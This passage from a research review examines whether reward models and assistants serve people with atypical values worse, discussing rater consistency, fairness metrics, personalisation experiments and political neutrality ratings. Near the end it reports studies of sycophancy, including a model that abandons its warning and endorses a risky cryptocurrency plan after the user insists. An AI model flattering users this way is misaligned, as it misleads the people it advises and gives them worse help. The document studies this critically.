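(The other solution, 0.8, would mean that people usually report the opposite of what they prefer.) A model that predicted everyone's true preferences perfectly would match their reports only 80% of the time. For any retest agreement $R$, this maximum accuracy is $\frac{1}{2}\big(1 + \sqrt{2R-1}\big)$. A reward model with 75% accuracy may therefore be close to the best possible, and if its accuracy is 10 points lower for another user than for Karin, that user's reports may just be less consistent.

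The ceiling depends on how strongly people prefer one answer. When participants had first called an answer "much" better, they chose it again 73.9% of the time, which gives a ceiling of 85%. When they had called it "slightly" better, the figures were 58.6% and 71%. With only 75 comparisons, the overall retest rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the ceiling from 69% to 88%, even if the comparisons were independent. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been ties rather than reversals.

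Recommender researchers call the same kind of limit the magic barrier. In an experiment in *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017), only 35% of users gave the same ratings each time they rated the same items. Ranking recommenders by their measured error becomes unreliable close to the barrier.

A retest can separate Daniel from a careless Karin. Imagine two users who each agree with the majority on 80% of pairs. One shares all the majority's preferences but slips one time in five, and the other never slips but really disagrees on a fifth of the pairs. If $t$ is the share of pairs on which a user truly agrees with the majority, the observed agreement $a$ is

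$$a = t(1-e) + (1-t)e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{a-e}{1-2e}$$

The careless user has a retest agreement of 68%, so $e = 0.2$ and $t = 1$. The dissenter has a retest agreement of 100%, so $e = 0$ and $t = 0.8$. With 20 repeated pairs, the standard error of a single person's retest rate is about 10 percentage points, so a study needs many repeats or has to combine information across people.

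Errors may not be independent, however. If someone misreads a question the same way twice, the error looks like a true preference on the retest. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent while answering different questions. Errors can also lean in one direction, which the algebra above doesn't allow for. In a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the others. Rewording questions and reordering answers would catch some of these problems, and asking people for their reasons would catch others.

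Removing raters who disagree with everyone else is a worse solution. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters on two datasets in which 15% and 19% of raters were known spammers. The filters often removed honest dissenters. Once the filters had removed more than about 5% of raters, the average ratings moved further from those of the honest raters. Most spammers' answers looked like other raters' answers, and the spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. A rater who always clicks the most common answer will look typical, so the group that is supposed to be well served can also include careless raters.

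*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) offers a statistical alternative, a model that estimates a separate correct answer for each group of raters and judges how careful each rater is by comparing them with their own group. In simulations with an 80:20 split between two groups, its estimates of raters' care correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard method that assumes a single correct answer. But researchers must first sort the raters into groups, and the model treats disagreement within a group as error. Daniel may not belong to any group the researchers would think of, so repeated questions are a better test for him.

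### Other differences between users

People with unusual values often ask unusual questions. If Daniel asks about the duties of an eldest son in a particular religious tradition, he may get a weak answer because the model has little information on the subject. Comparing the assistant with the best version of the same model removes some of this problem, since the lack of information lowers both ratings. Researchers can also have everyone rate answers to a common set of questions, and have Karin rate the answers to some of Daniel's questions by her own standards. If she also finds them poor, the topic is at least part of the reason.

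Language can confound the measurement in the same way. A model that writes clumsy Hindi will disappoint Hindi speakers whatever their values, so if most of the atypical users in a study write in Hindi, the slope will mix the effect of language with the effect of values. The safest comparison is between typical and atypical users who write in the same language.

A personalised reward model may predict Daniel's choices badly because it has seen only five of them. Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *From Efficiency to Equity* when they trained a model on 22 people's judgements of street photographs. The participants had judged different numbers of pairs, so the researchers could not tell how much this contributed to the differences in accuracy. They avoided the problem in a second experiment by using 1,000 people who had each rated the same 100 jokes.

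People also use rating scales differently. In the street-photograph data, accuracy tended to be higher for people who kept their scores close to zero. Someone who never rates anything above 7 or below 5 can't have a shortfall of more than 2 points, however bad the answer. Asking users to choose between the best version and the ordinary one, and counting how often the best version wins, gives a check that doesn't depend on the scale.

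### What people prefer and what helps them

Lower ratings show that users like responses less, not necessarily that the responses serve them less well. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave 126 people multi-step maths and trivia questions, with two AI-written plans for answering each. Participants said which plan they expected to help more, then worked through one assigned at random. Across 4,388 attempts, the researchers measured how accurately and quickly people answered, adjusting for differences in skill.

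The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of maths questions and 56% of trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%. In one basketball problem, most people chose a familiar approach that led to the right answer 30% of the time over one that always did. Differences in people's needs don't explain this, because people did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen. A model that learned each person's preferences perfectly would therefore not have helped them solve more problems.

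For questions with a checkable answer, then, a study should measure success as well as ratings. Daniel's question about moving abroad has no such answer, and whether a response is good depends largely on his own judgement. But his first impression may not last, so researchers could ask him again some months later, after he has acted on the advice, whether the response helped him think about what he cares about.

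### Reducing the gap to one number

Fairness researchers often summarise results by the worst-served person or group, or by the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. Gowaikar and colleagues applied both to the errors of preference models. For the shortfalls $s_u$ of $n$ users with mean $\bar{s}$, the Gini coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sum_u \sum_v |s_u - s_v|}{2n^2\,\bar{s}}$$

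It is 0 if everyone has the same shortfall and approaches 1 if one person in a large population has all of it. The table applies these measures to the invented ratings and a version in which everyone gains 3 points.

| Measure | Before training | After training | If everyone had gained 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest shortfall | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Slope (per 10 points of atypicality) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

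The largest shortfall improves even as the gap between Karin and Daniel widens. The Gini coefficient triples when everyone gains the same amount, because unchanged differences are divided by a smaller average. Only the slope does not change in that case. It is also the only one of the three measures that depends on who has which shortfall. If Karin swapped shortfalls with Daniel, and Ana with Mei, the other two measures would stay the same.

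Chance also raises the Gini coefficient. Zhao and colleagues tested their reward models on 20 pairs per simulated user. If a model's true accuracy were 80% for every user, the measured accuracies would still have a standard deviation of about 9 points and a Gini coefficient of about 0.06. Chance would not bias the slope in either direction, provided the atypicality scores came from other pairs. But a straight line can miss a gap that affects only the most unusual users, so researchers should also report the results by fifths, as Pan and colleagues did for recommenders.

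In the joke experiment, the average error fell during training while the Gini coefficient and the largest error both rose. The rise in the largest error is more worrying, since the Gini coefficient can rise just because the average error falls. The Kuznets ratio, which divides the total error of the worst-served fifth by that of the best-served fifth, was about 4.8. Rescaling people's scores another way reduced the ratio to 2.8 but more than tripled the average error, perhaps partly because rescaling also changes the units of error. A developer can improve a score on an inequality measure by making everyone's results worse. For this reason, Pan and colleagues reject equal service as a goal and aim to improve results for the worst-served users without worsening them for anyone else.

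### Could a popularity metric be adapted?

ΔGAP, the metric from the early recommender studies, compares the average popularity of recommended items with that of the items users chose themselves. Schirmer and colleagues argue that a good measure of popularity bias should capture whether recommendations are too popular or too obscure, by how much, and whether they are as varied in popularity as the user's own choices. It should also be unaffected by the size of the dataset or by a single huge hit. The per-user version of ΔGAP doesn't capture variety and can be skewed by a single hit. Another common metric sorts items into low, medium and high popularity, and can give the same score to recommendations that are too popular and to ones that are too obscure.

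Their alternative is popularity quantile calibration. For a chosen share $\tau$, such as 40%, researchers find the popularity level $s^{(\tau)}$ at or below which that share of a user's recommendations fall. They then compute $\hat{\tau}$, the share of the user's own history at or below the same level. If the recommendations match the history in popularity, $\hat{\tau} = \tau$ for every $\tau$. The calibration curve plots $\hat{\tau}$ against $\tau$, and it lies above the diagonal when recommendations are too popular. The calibration error is the average squared gap between $\tau$ and $\hat{\tau}$ over several values of $\tau$. Squaring removes the direction of the gap, so researchers still need the curve to tell whether recommendations are too popular or too obscure.

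For an assistant, the natural replacement for popularity is an answer's support, the share of people who would choose it over the alternatives. Suppose Daniel's choices on five questions had 20%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 80% support, and the assistant's answers had 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%. Two of the assistant's five answers have support of 70% or less, so $\tau = 0.4$. Four of Daniel's five choices have support of 70% or less, so $\hat{\tau} = 0.8$. The point (0.4, 0.8) lies well above the diagonal, which means the assistant's answers are more conventional than Daniel's choices. The calibration error over the levels 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 is 0.104.

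Popularity is harder to measure for an assistant's answers than for films. A film's popularity is a simple count, but an assistant writes a new answer each time, so researchers must first decide which answers are of the same kind. They then need many people to judge each kind, and the share who favor it depends on the alternatives. With ten judges per question, that share can only change in steps of ten percentage points.

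A good score also wouldn't mean that Daniel was well served, because the metric only compares how unusual the answers are. An assistant could match his mix of common and uncommon choices by giving him an eccentric answer about spreadsheets and the majority's answer about his parents.

Daniel could also choose only among the answers he had seen. If no model has ever offered him an answer like B, his record contains only the versions of A he found most acceptable. The assistant could then match that record perfectly and still never give him the answer he would have preferred.

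## Do reward models predict atypical users less well?

A pooled reward model is bound to be less accurate for people who often disagree with the majority, so experiments that give the model data about the user are more informative.

### The gap in a pooled model

DSP, one of the datasets that Zhao and colleagues used, shows how large a gap simple arithmetic can produce. It contains answers to each question in five styles: academic, business, literary, entertaining and plain. The researchers simulated 500 users, each of whom always prefers one style. Of these users, 60% prefer academic, 25% prefer business, and 5% prefer each of the other three. Every test pair contains an answer in the user's favourite style and one in another style, picked at random.

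A large gap in accuracy was predictable from these proportions alone. A pooled model that learned them perfectly would rank academic answers first, business answers second and the three rare styles equal third. It would be right every time for users who like academic answers and 75% of the time for those who like business answers, or 93% for the two groups combined. For users who like a rare style, such as literary, it would be wrong whenever the alternative was academic or business and would have to guess when it was another rare style, so it would be right 25% of the time. The real pooled model scored 79% for the common styles and 31% for the rare ones.

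### Models that know who is choosing

Zhao and colleagues then tested three methods that use information about the user. P-RLHF learns a list of numbers for each user and adds it to the model's input. Variational preference learning (VPL) infers a hidden description of the user from past choices. Group preference optimisation (GPO) trains an extra module to predict a person's choices from a few examples. The minority in DSP is everyone who prefers one of the three rare styles, and in a second dataset, Personal-LLM, it is the 15 users out of 100 with the lowest support rates.

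| Method | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 56.67% | 87.88% | 31.47% | 78.76% |
| VPL | 50.33% | 86.71% | 30.91% | 77.18% |
| GPO | 34.00% | 88.82% | 33.73% | 78.22% |
| P-RLHF | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |

VPL and GPO made little difference on DSP, and on Personal-LLM they predicted minority users worse than the pooled model did. P-RLHF cut the gap from 47 points to 9 on DSP, but only from 31 to 19 on Personal-LLM. The minority figures for Personal-LLM come from only 300 choices (15 users with 20 test pairs each), but that is enough to rule out chance as the explanation for a 19-point gap.

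Perhaps minority users are simply harder to predict. To check, we can look at what happened when Zhao and colleagues continued training the P-RLHF model on minority users' choices alone. Its accuracy for them rose to 86.67% on Personal-LLM and 82.73% on DSP, while accuracy for the majority fell to 74.47% and 49.41%. So the data contained enough information to predict minority users well, and a model of the same size could learn it. Ordinary training on everyone's data left much of it unused. (PAFO, the researchers' own remedy, reached 75% for the minority on Personal-LLM without lowering the majority's accuracy.)

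However, every user in this study is simulated. For Personal-LLM, ten existing reward models scored eight answers to each prompt. A simulated user is a set of weights on those ten scores and prefers whichever answer has the highest weighted total. Zhao and colleagues chose a setting that puts nearly all of a user's weight on a single reward model. Each of the 100 users is therefore nearly a copy of one reward model, and the minority probably consists mostly of near-copies of one or two models whose scores differ from the rest.

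Simulated users never choose carelessly, so carelessness can't explain the gap. But their disagreements need not reflect different values. The DSP users were designed to prefer different styles. One literary user prefers a rhyming answer to "Name three things a person needs for a successful job hunt", and P-RLHF gave that answer about a 2% chance of being preferred to an ordinary numbered list. The pairs in Personal-LLM are also unusually easy, because each one sets a user's favourite of the eight answers against their least favourite. The experiments are good evidence that information about users doesn't close the gap by itself. They can't show how large the gap would be for Daniel, because the researchers decided how many users would be unusual and in what way.

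### When other people's choices help

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. It counted people as minority users if their choices matched the majority vote less than half the time. This definition is strict, since someone who disagreed with the majority on 40% of questions would not qualify.

| Dataset | Users | Match with majority vote | Pooled model | Separate model for each user | Shared model with user information |
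|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 51–59% | 49% | 80% | 86% |
| TL;DR | 5 real | 81–87% | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 33–93% | 74% | 86% | 88% |

The last three columns give average accuracy with the most training data. The shared model takes the same approach as P-RLHF.

Personalisation could add only a few percentage points of accuracy on TL;DR, a dataset of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The majority vote matched at least 81% of each annotator's choices. Dong and colleagues think that people are unlikely to be more than 90% consistent with themselves, and the retest results from the memory experiment suggest that the limit is even lower. The models were also much less accurate than the majority vote, so their main problem was predicting the preferences the annotators shared. The five annotators were the only real people in the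 study, and none was a minority user, so their results provide no evidence about atypical users.

P-SOUPS assigns its users conflicting preferences about expertise, detail and style, so some users disagree with each other on every pair of responses. These preferences cancelled out, and a reward model trained on all the users' pooled data did no better than guessing. This shows that pooling failed, but not that it served atypical users worse, because no user was close enough to the majority to be better served than the rest.

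Only the Personal-LLM dataset had a minority user, User 8, who agreed with the majority vote 33% of the time. In this version of the dataset, which differs from the one Zhao and colleagues used, eight reward models each stand in for one user.

| Method | User 8 | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, before further training | 40% | 65% |
| Pooled model | 35% | 77% |
| Shared model with the user's ID in the prompt | 36% | 79% |
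| VPL | 35% | 77% |
| Language model shown similar past choices | 60% | 47% |
| GPO | 81% | 71% |
| Separate model for each user | 71% | 82% |
| Shared model with a learned user description | 57% | 88% |

Pooled training improved predictions for the other users on average but worsened them for user 8. VPL's results match the pooled model's for all eight users, which suggests it learned nothing about who was choosing.

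The last two rows are the most useful. Learning from everybody gave better predictions than separate models for six of the other seven users, but its predictions for user 8 were 14 points less accurate. Pan and colleagues described the same problem in collaborative filtering. Separate models scored 71% for user 8 and 73% for user 7, who was not a minority user, so user 8 was not exceptionally hard to predict from their own choices. Separate models also have drawbacks, including weaker safety on this dataset.

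User 8 is only one simulated user, and the results for GPO show how little we can conclude from one. GPO predicted user 8 better than any other method did, but it was the worst method for minority users on Personal-LLM in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. The two teams used different base models, users and amounts of data, so the disagreement has no single obvious cause.

### Real annotators

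Studying real people in this way requires many choices from each person. Dong and colleagues consider PRISM, the dataset of conversations about values, too small for modeling individual participants.

In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of answers from Anthropic's older dataset. The annotators judged which answer was more helpful, or which was more harmless, or chose "neutral". Each of the two tasks had 21 annotators, with ten people doing both, and each annotator made 100 judgements per task. Three people judged every pair. The study then tested how well four language models predicted each person's judgements after seeing between one and eight of that person's earlier ones. Some versions also included the annotator's spoken explanations or a log of their clicks and scrolling.

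| Prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The majority verdict of the three annotators | 79.8% | 76.7% |
| The simulated judge | 49.0% | 52.7% |
| The person's own most common verdict | 50.2% | 46.4% |
| The most common verdict overall | 45.1% | 34.3% |

The majority verdict looks far better than the simulated judge, but it includes the vote of the person it is supposed to predict. Even if all three people chose at random, their majority verdict would match 71% of their individual verdicts, leaving out pairs with no majority. A fairer comparison is with one other annotator. If $u$ is the share of these pairs on which all three agree, the majority matches everyone on those pairs and two people out of three on the rest. For harmlessness,

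$$u + \tfrac{2}{3}(1-u) = 0.798, \qquad u \approx 0.39$$

Two of the annotators then agree with probability $u + \frac{1}{3}(1-u)$, which is about 60% for harmlessness and about 53% for helpfulness. So another annotator's verdict would have been a better guide than the simulated judge on harmlessness, and about as good on helpfulness.

People disagreed with the majority in 20% of their harmlessness verdicts and 23% of their helpfulness verdicts. The simulated judge predicted 37% and 36% of these dissenting verdicts correctly, whereas the majority verdict is wrong on all of them by definition. The judge's accuracy on the remaining verdicts works out to 52% and 58%. This gap wasn't inevitable, because the judge had examples of each person's choices. He et al. count the 37% and 36% as evidence that the judge captured something individual, but random guessing among three options would get 33%.

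Better evidence comes from a comparison in which the judge saw somebody else's examples. Showing it the right person's examples instead raised accuracy from 45.0% to 47.7% on harmlessness and from 47.1% to 51.5% on helpfulness. Spoken explanations helped further, while the interaction logs tended to make predictions worse.

The study also found that the simulated judge was less accurate for annotators who disagreed with the others more often, with correlations of −0.46 for harmlessness and −0.68 for helpfulness. The neutral option may explain part of this. Annotators chose it 44% of the time for harmlessness and 31% for helpfulness, far more often than the language models did, so predictions were likely to be worse for annotators who chose it often. After adjusting for neutral verdicts, the correlations were −0.58 for harmlessness and −0.43 for helpfulness, though the helpfulness correlation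 was no longer statistically significant.

These correlations fit the idea that unusual preferences are harder to predict, but they would also appear if some annotators were careless. No annotator repeated their judgements, so the study can't distinguish these explanations. Among the ten people who did both tasks, being hard to predict on one was only weakly correlated with being hard to predict on the other (0.18). A stable outlook that affected both tasks should have produced a stronger correlation, although ten people are too few to be sure. The judges were general language models with a handful of examples in the prompt, and a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons might do better.

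Older studies of text classifiers have many more annotators. In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023), Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues trained models to predict whether people would find a post offensive, ironic or toxic. They compared two groups of annotators, the quarter who agreed with the majority least often and everyone else.

| Task | Annotators | Accuracy gap, pooled labels | Accuracy gap, model with annotator information |
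|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 819 | 14 points | 7 points |
| Irony | 74 | 14 points | 12 points |
| Toxicity | 334 | 20 points | 5 points |

The first gap again follows from the definition, so only the second is informative. As in the simulations, information about individuals reduced the gap but didn't remove it. The gap between annotators who had labelled few posts and the rest was smaller, at 2 to 6 points for the same model, so a lack of data probably isn't the whole explanation. Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't distinguish honest disagreement from careless labelling. Their models also judged single posts rather than choosing between an assistant's answers, but whether a post is offensive is closer to a question of values than whether a job-hunting tip should rhyme.

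### Where people disagree most

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested six leading reward models on answers to open-ended requests. For each of 50 prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of answers. The reward models' scores correlated much less with the average human rating when people disagreed strongly, and also when they rated the answers about equally good. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the study's claims about how similar language models' answers are, but they do not examine this result.

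Some of the drop is a statistical effect. If 25 people spread their ratings evenly from 1 to 5, the average is 3, so the most disputed answers tend to have similar averages. Even a good reward model would then have little variation to predict, and its correlation with the averages would fall.

The result also concerns disputed answers rather than atypical people. A reward model could predict ratings of disputed answers poorly but be wrong about different users each time. To find out whether it is consistently wrong about the same people, researchers would have to follow each rater across many prompts and compare the model's scores with that person's own ratings instead of the average.

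## Do finished assistants serve atypical users worse?

An assistant may still serve Daniel well even if its reward model misjudges his preferences, because other training signals also shape its answers. Researchers have studied which opinions finished assistants express, how much their answers vary, and how satisfied different users are. Of these, only satisfaction directly measures how well an assistant serves its users, and it can mislead if the assistant pleases people by agreeing with them.

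### The opinions assistants voice

Researchers usually measure a model's opinions with a political questionnaire. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that models' answers to the Political Compass Test put them on the libertarian left. Telling the models to answer as a centrist changed their answers little. But *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested 66 models on Swiss political material, including the voting guide Smartvote, and found that the lean depends on the instrument.

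This kind of evidence is a poor guide to how well an assistant would serve Daniel, who didn't ask about its politics. An assistant that gives progressive answers on a political questionnaire may still write him an excellent answer B, and one that scores exactly in the centre could build the same moral assumption into all its family advice.

### The same model before and after

Comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the assistant made from it gives better evidence about causes. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for three open models. Each version played survey participants and answered 59 economic questions from the Pew Research Center in free text, and an AI judge sorted the answers into Pew's four options. Each version also directly estimated what percentage of people had chosen each option. The table shows the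 share of answers that would have to change to match the real results, averaged over the general public and six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants.

| Model | Playing participants: base | Playing participants: assistant | Estimating: base | Estimating: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8% | 37.2% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4% | 42.7% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

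On this measure, the base models did barely better than giving every option 25%, which would produce an error of 27.1%, and the assistants did much worse. The assistants' answers were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in their word pairs. But two of the three assistants estimated the percentages better than their base models did. They still contained information about how many people hold less common opinions, but rarely produced those opinions when playing a participant. This is mildly encouraging for Daniel, because it suggests that an assistant that never offers B unprompted may still be able to write it.

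The assistants also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. An assistant that guesses Daniel's religion from his question could therefore give him an exaggerated version of what its members believe. But the experiment only tested how the models play survey participants, which is a different task from giving advice.

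In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found a similar change using data from 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. In nearly every comparison, assistants predicted people's responses less well than their base models did. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, but it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Part of this difference may be harmless or even useful, since an assistant doesn't need to reproduce people's reasoning errors.

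Both studies compare models before and after all of their later training, so they can't isolate the effect of preferences. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, came closer to doing that. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on answers that people had written and voted on at Reddit and Stack Exchange. Each answer $y_i$ to a question had a weight based on its standardised vote score $s_i$:

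$$q_\lambda(y_i \mid x) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, all answers count equally. With $\lambda = 1$, three answers scoring −1, 0 and 1 get weights of 9%, 24% and 67%. With $\lambda = -1$, the weights reverse, so the least popular answer counts most.

The models assigned a lower probability to unseen human answers when the weighting favoured popular answers than when it was equal. The probability was also lower when the weighting favoured unpopular answers, and in all forty runs in which the researchers shuffled the weights at random. Any uneven weighting makes some human answers less likely, and the votes only determine which answers those are.

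The results for DPO were more mixed. When the researchers first fitted a model to the human answers, DPO moved its answers away from them in all four combinations of model and dataset. When they started from the ordinary assistant, DPO on the same human-written pairs moved its answers closer to human ones in three of the four. Preference training can narrow the range of answers, but the outcome depends on the starting point and on who wrote the answers. Nobody with unusual values rated the results, and some of the answers that became less likely were presumably just bad.

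### Feedback from different groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how much an assistant's behavior depends on who gives the feedback. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. A small model without safety filtering wrote the answers, and for some of them it was given instructions, such as to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy.

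Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression and are probably differences in odds, so the gaps in the scores may be much smaller.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on different versions of the feedback, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. The table shows how much the scores differed when one choice changed. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

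| What differed in training | What GPT-4o-mini scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal or conservative raters | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| White or Black raters | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Female or male raters | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| Five-point or two-point rating scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| All ratings or the majority verdict | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| All ratings or only unanimous ones | Toxicity | 0.203 |
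| DPO or GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |

In Ali and colleagues' study, the training method and the treatment of disagreement had stronger effects than the choice of raters. The rating scale mattered only about as much as the choice of raters, so their claim that technical choices had stronger effects does not hold for it.

Using only unanimous ratings probably did badly in part because raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, which left little to train on. But the amount of data doesn't explain everything, because averaging the ratings and taking the majority verdict both leave one rating per answer, and averaging worked much better. It reduced toxicity by 0.229, compared with 0.158 for the majority verdict and 0.242 for keeping every rating. An average still reflects a minority's strong objection, which a majority verdict discards.

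The experiment shows that a group's feedback measurably changes a model, but it doesn't show that anyone was better served. Conservative raters never tried the model tuned on conservative feedback. If GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness reflect a standard closer to that of liberals, they would favour the model tuned on liberal feedback, whatever conservatives thought of it. People within each group also agreed only modestly about toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement), so a model tuned for one group still pools the judgments of people who disagree.

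### What people ask of an assistant

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed short texts in which 1,500 people described, in their own words, how an AI should behave. The texts came from PRISM, the dataset of conversations about values. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, with representative samples from Britain and the United States. A researcher coded which values each participant asked for or rejected. A second person coded a sample, and agreement between the two was only moderate, so the counts are rough.

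Truthfulness came first, with 49% asking for it, and no other value reached a quarter. This does not mean that most people disagreed about the rest. The texts averaged 40 words, and people tend to leave out what they take for granted. Direct conflict was less common, and it mostly concerned the assistant's manner and limits:

| Should an assistant ... | In favour | Against | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
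| seem human? | 131 | 76 | 22 |
| have guardrails on its content? | 106 | 38 | 18 |
| adapt to the user or situation? | 183 | 17 | 3 |
| try to influence users' views? | 12 | 265 | 5 |

People who use the same word can also want conflicting things. Some people who asked for truth wanted expert consensus, while others wanted facts even if they were unpopular or politically incorrect. An assistant could satisfy one group by doing what the other dislikes.

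Only one of the 1,500 respondents asked for an AI that honours elders, two asked for collectivism and five for devoutness. More people may share Daniel's values than these counts suggest, because the survey is better evidence of how people want assistants to behave than of the values they bring to their own questions. Daniel might organise his life around his duty to his parents and still, when asked to instruct an AI, write only that it should be accurate and polite.

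### Ratings from people on opposite sides

The most useful study on satisfaction with recent assistants is *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, by Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026). They write that AI companies already tune their models against tests of political neutrality, citing tests by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They object that these tests cover only liberal or conservative slant in American terms, use opaque methods and don't ask people to rate the answers.

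For their own test, they chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion and gun control, and took questions about them from Reddit. Then 7,434 Americans each stated their position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
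| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT 5.4, written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The GPT 5.4 rows give a rough estimate of each side's shortfall, because the same model wrote both the default answers and the better-liked ones. People on the conservative side rated the default answers 0.60 and the better-liked ones 0.74, a shortfall of 0.14. People on the liberal side rated them 0.72 and 0.75, a shortfall of 0.03. With the balanced answer, the shortfall was 0.06 for both sides. This is the clearest evidence here that a deployed assistant serves people with some values worse than people with other values, and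 that an instruction can close much of the gap. It doesn't show that preference training caused the gap, since nobody rated a version of GPT 5.4 from before that training.

It also doesn't show that the assistant underserves people with rare values. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues with many people on both sides, so someone on the conservative side of one may be typical. The liberal lean also varied by issue, and most models' default answers did better with the conservative side on school vouchers and hate speech.

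Average ratings could also hide poor results for people like Daniel. Participants gave 7% of the default answers very low ratings, averaging 0.25 or less over seven questions. Some of these participants complained that the answer applied cost-benefit analysis to a moral problem, much as answer A does to Daniel's. Researchers would need more than four positions per person to learn whether such ratings come mainly from people with unusual outlooks. Participants often mixed liberal and conservative positions, and views on labour unions and the death penalty were nearly unrelated to the main political divide, so a person can hold an unusual combination of views that are each common.

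Balanced answers have limits too. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one written for their side. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought the question had only one side. An answer with a paragraph for each of two camps also leaves out the views of users who belong to neither.

Whether mentioning someone's view is enough depends on how researchers word the question. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a benchmark in which an AI judge predicts whether a user would feel that the whole answer represents their view. The paper modifies the judge's prompt so that an answer also gets credit for including the user's view among others. If answer A had a sentence about duty to parents, it might pass the modified test but fail the original, and Daniel would still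 have to work out the rest himself.

Another large source of ratings is HUMAINE, a leaderboard with 174,000 votes on pairs of answers from 33 models, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Different groups favour different assistants, but rankings don't measure how satisfied anyone is. A group could rank the models in an unusual order and still like them all, or rank them as everyone else does and find even the top model poor. Neither HUMAINE's breakdown nor the study by Stray and colleagues relates satisfaction to how unusual a person's values are.

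### Agreement with whoever is speaking

An assistant can also win approval through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. If Daniel mentions that he is inclined to stay near his parents, a sycophantic assistant will tell him this is a fine decision, and it will praise Karin for leaving. This probably raises Daniel's satisfaction more than Karin's, because the default answer already suits her. Sycophancy could therefore narrow the gap in ratings without helping Daniel with his actual problem, such as finding a career that fits around his parents' care. It also works only once he has revealed what he thinks. In the original example, he and Karin ask in the same words, so the assistant has nothing to agree with.

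Ratings can also mislead in the other direction. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read 50 conversations from PRISM and found two in which the user picked the answer with the most factual mistakes. In another, a dissatisfied user dismissed correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda, but a more agreeable answer would have been worse.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that someone with minority values gets a model that "mirrors back whatever the user already believes". To test how two models responded to pressure, they scripted conversations in which a user made a contested claim while asking for advice, then insisted on it without a new argument. In their example, a user plans to put an emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The model warns against it, the user says the model is being too cautious, and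 the model endorses the plan.

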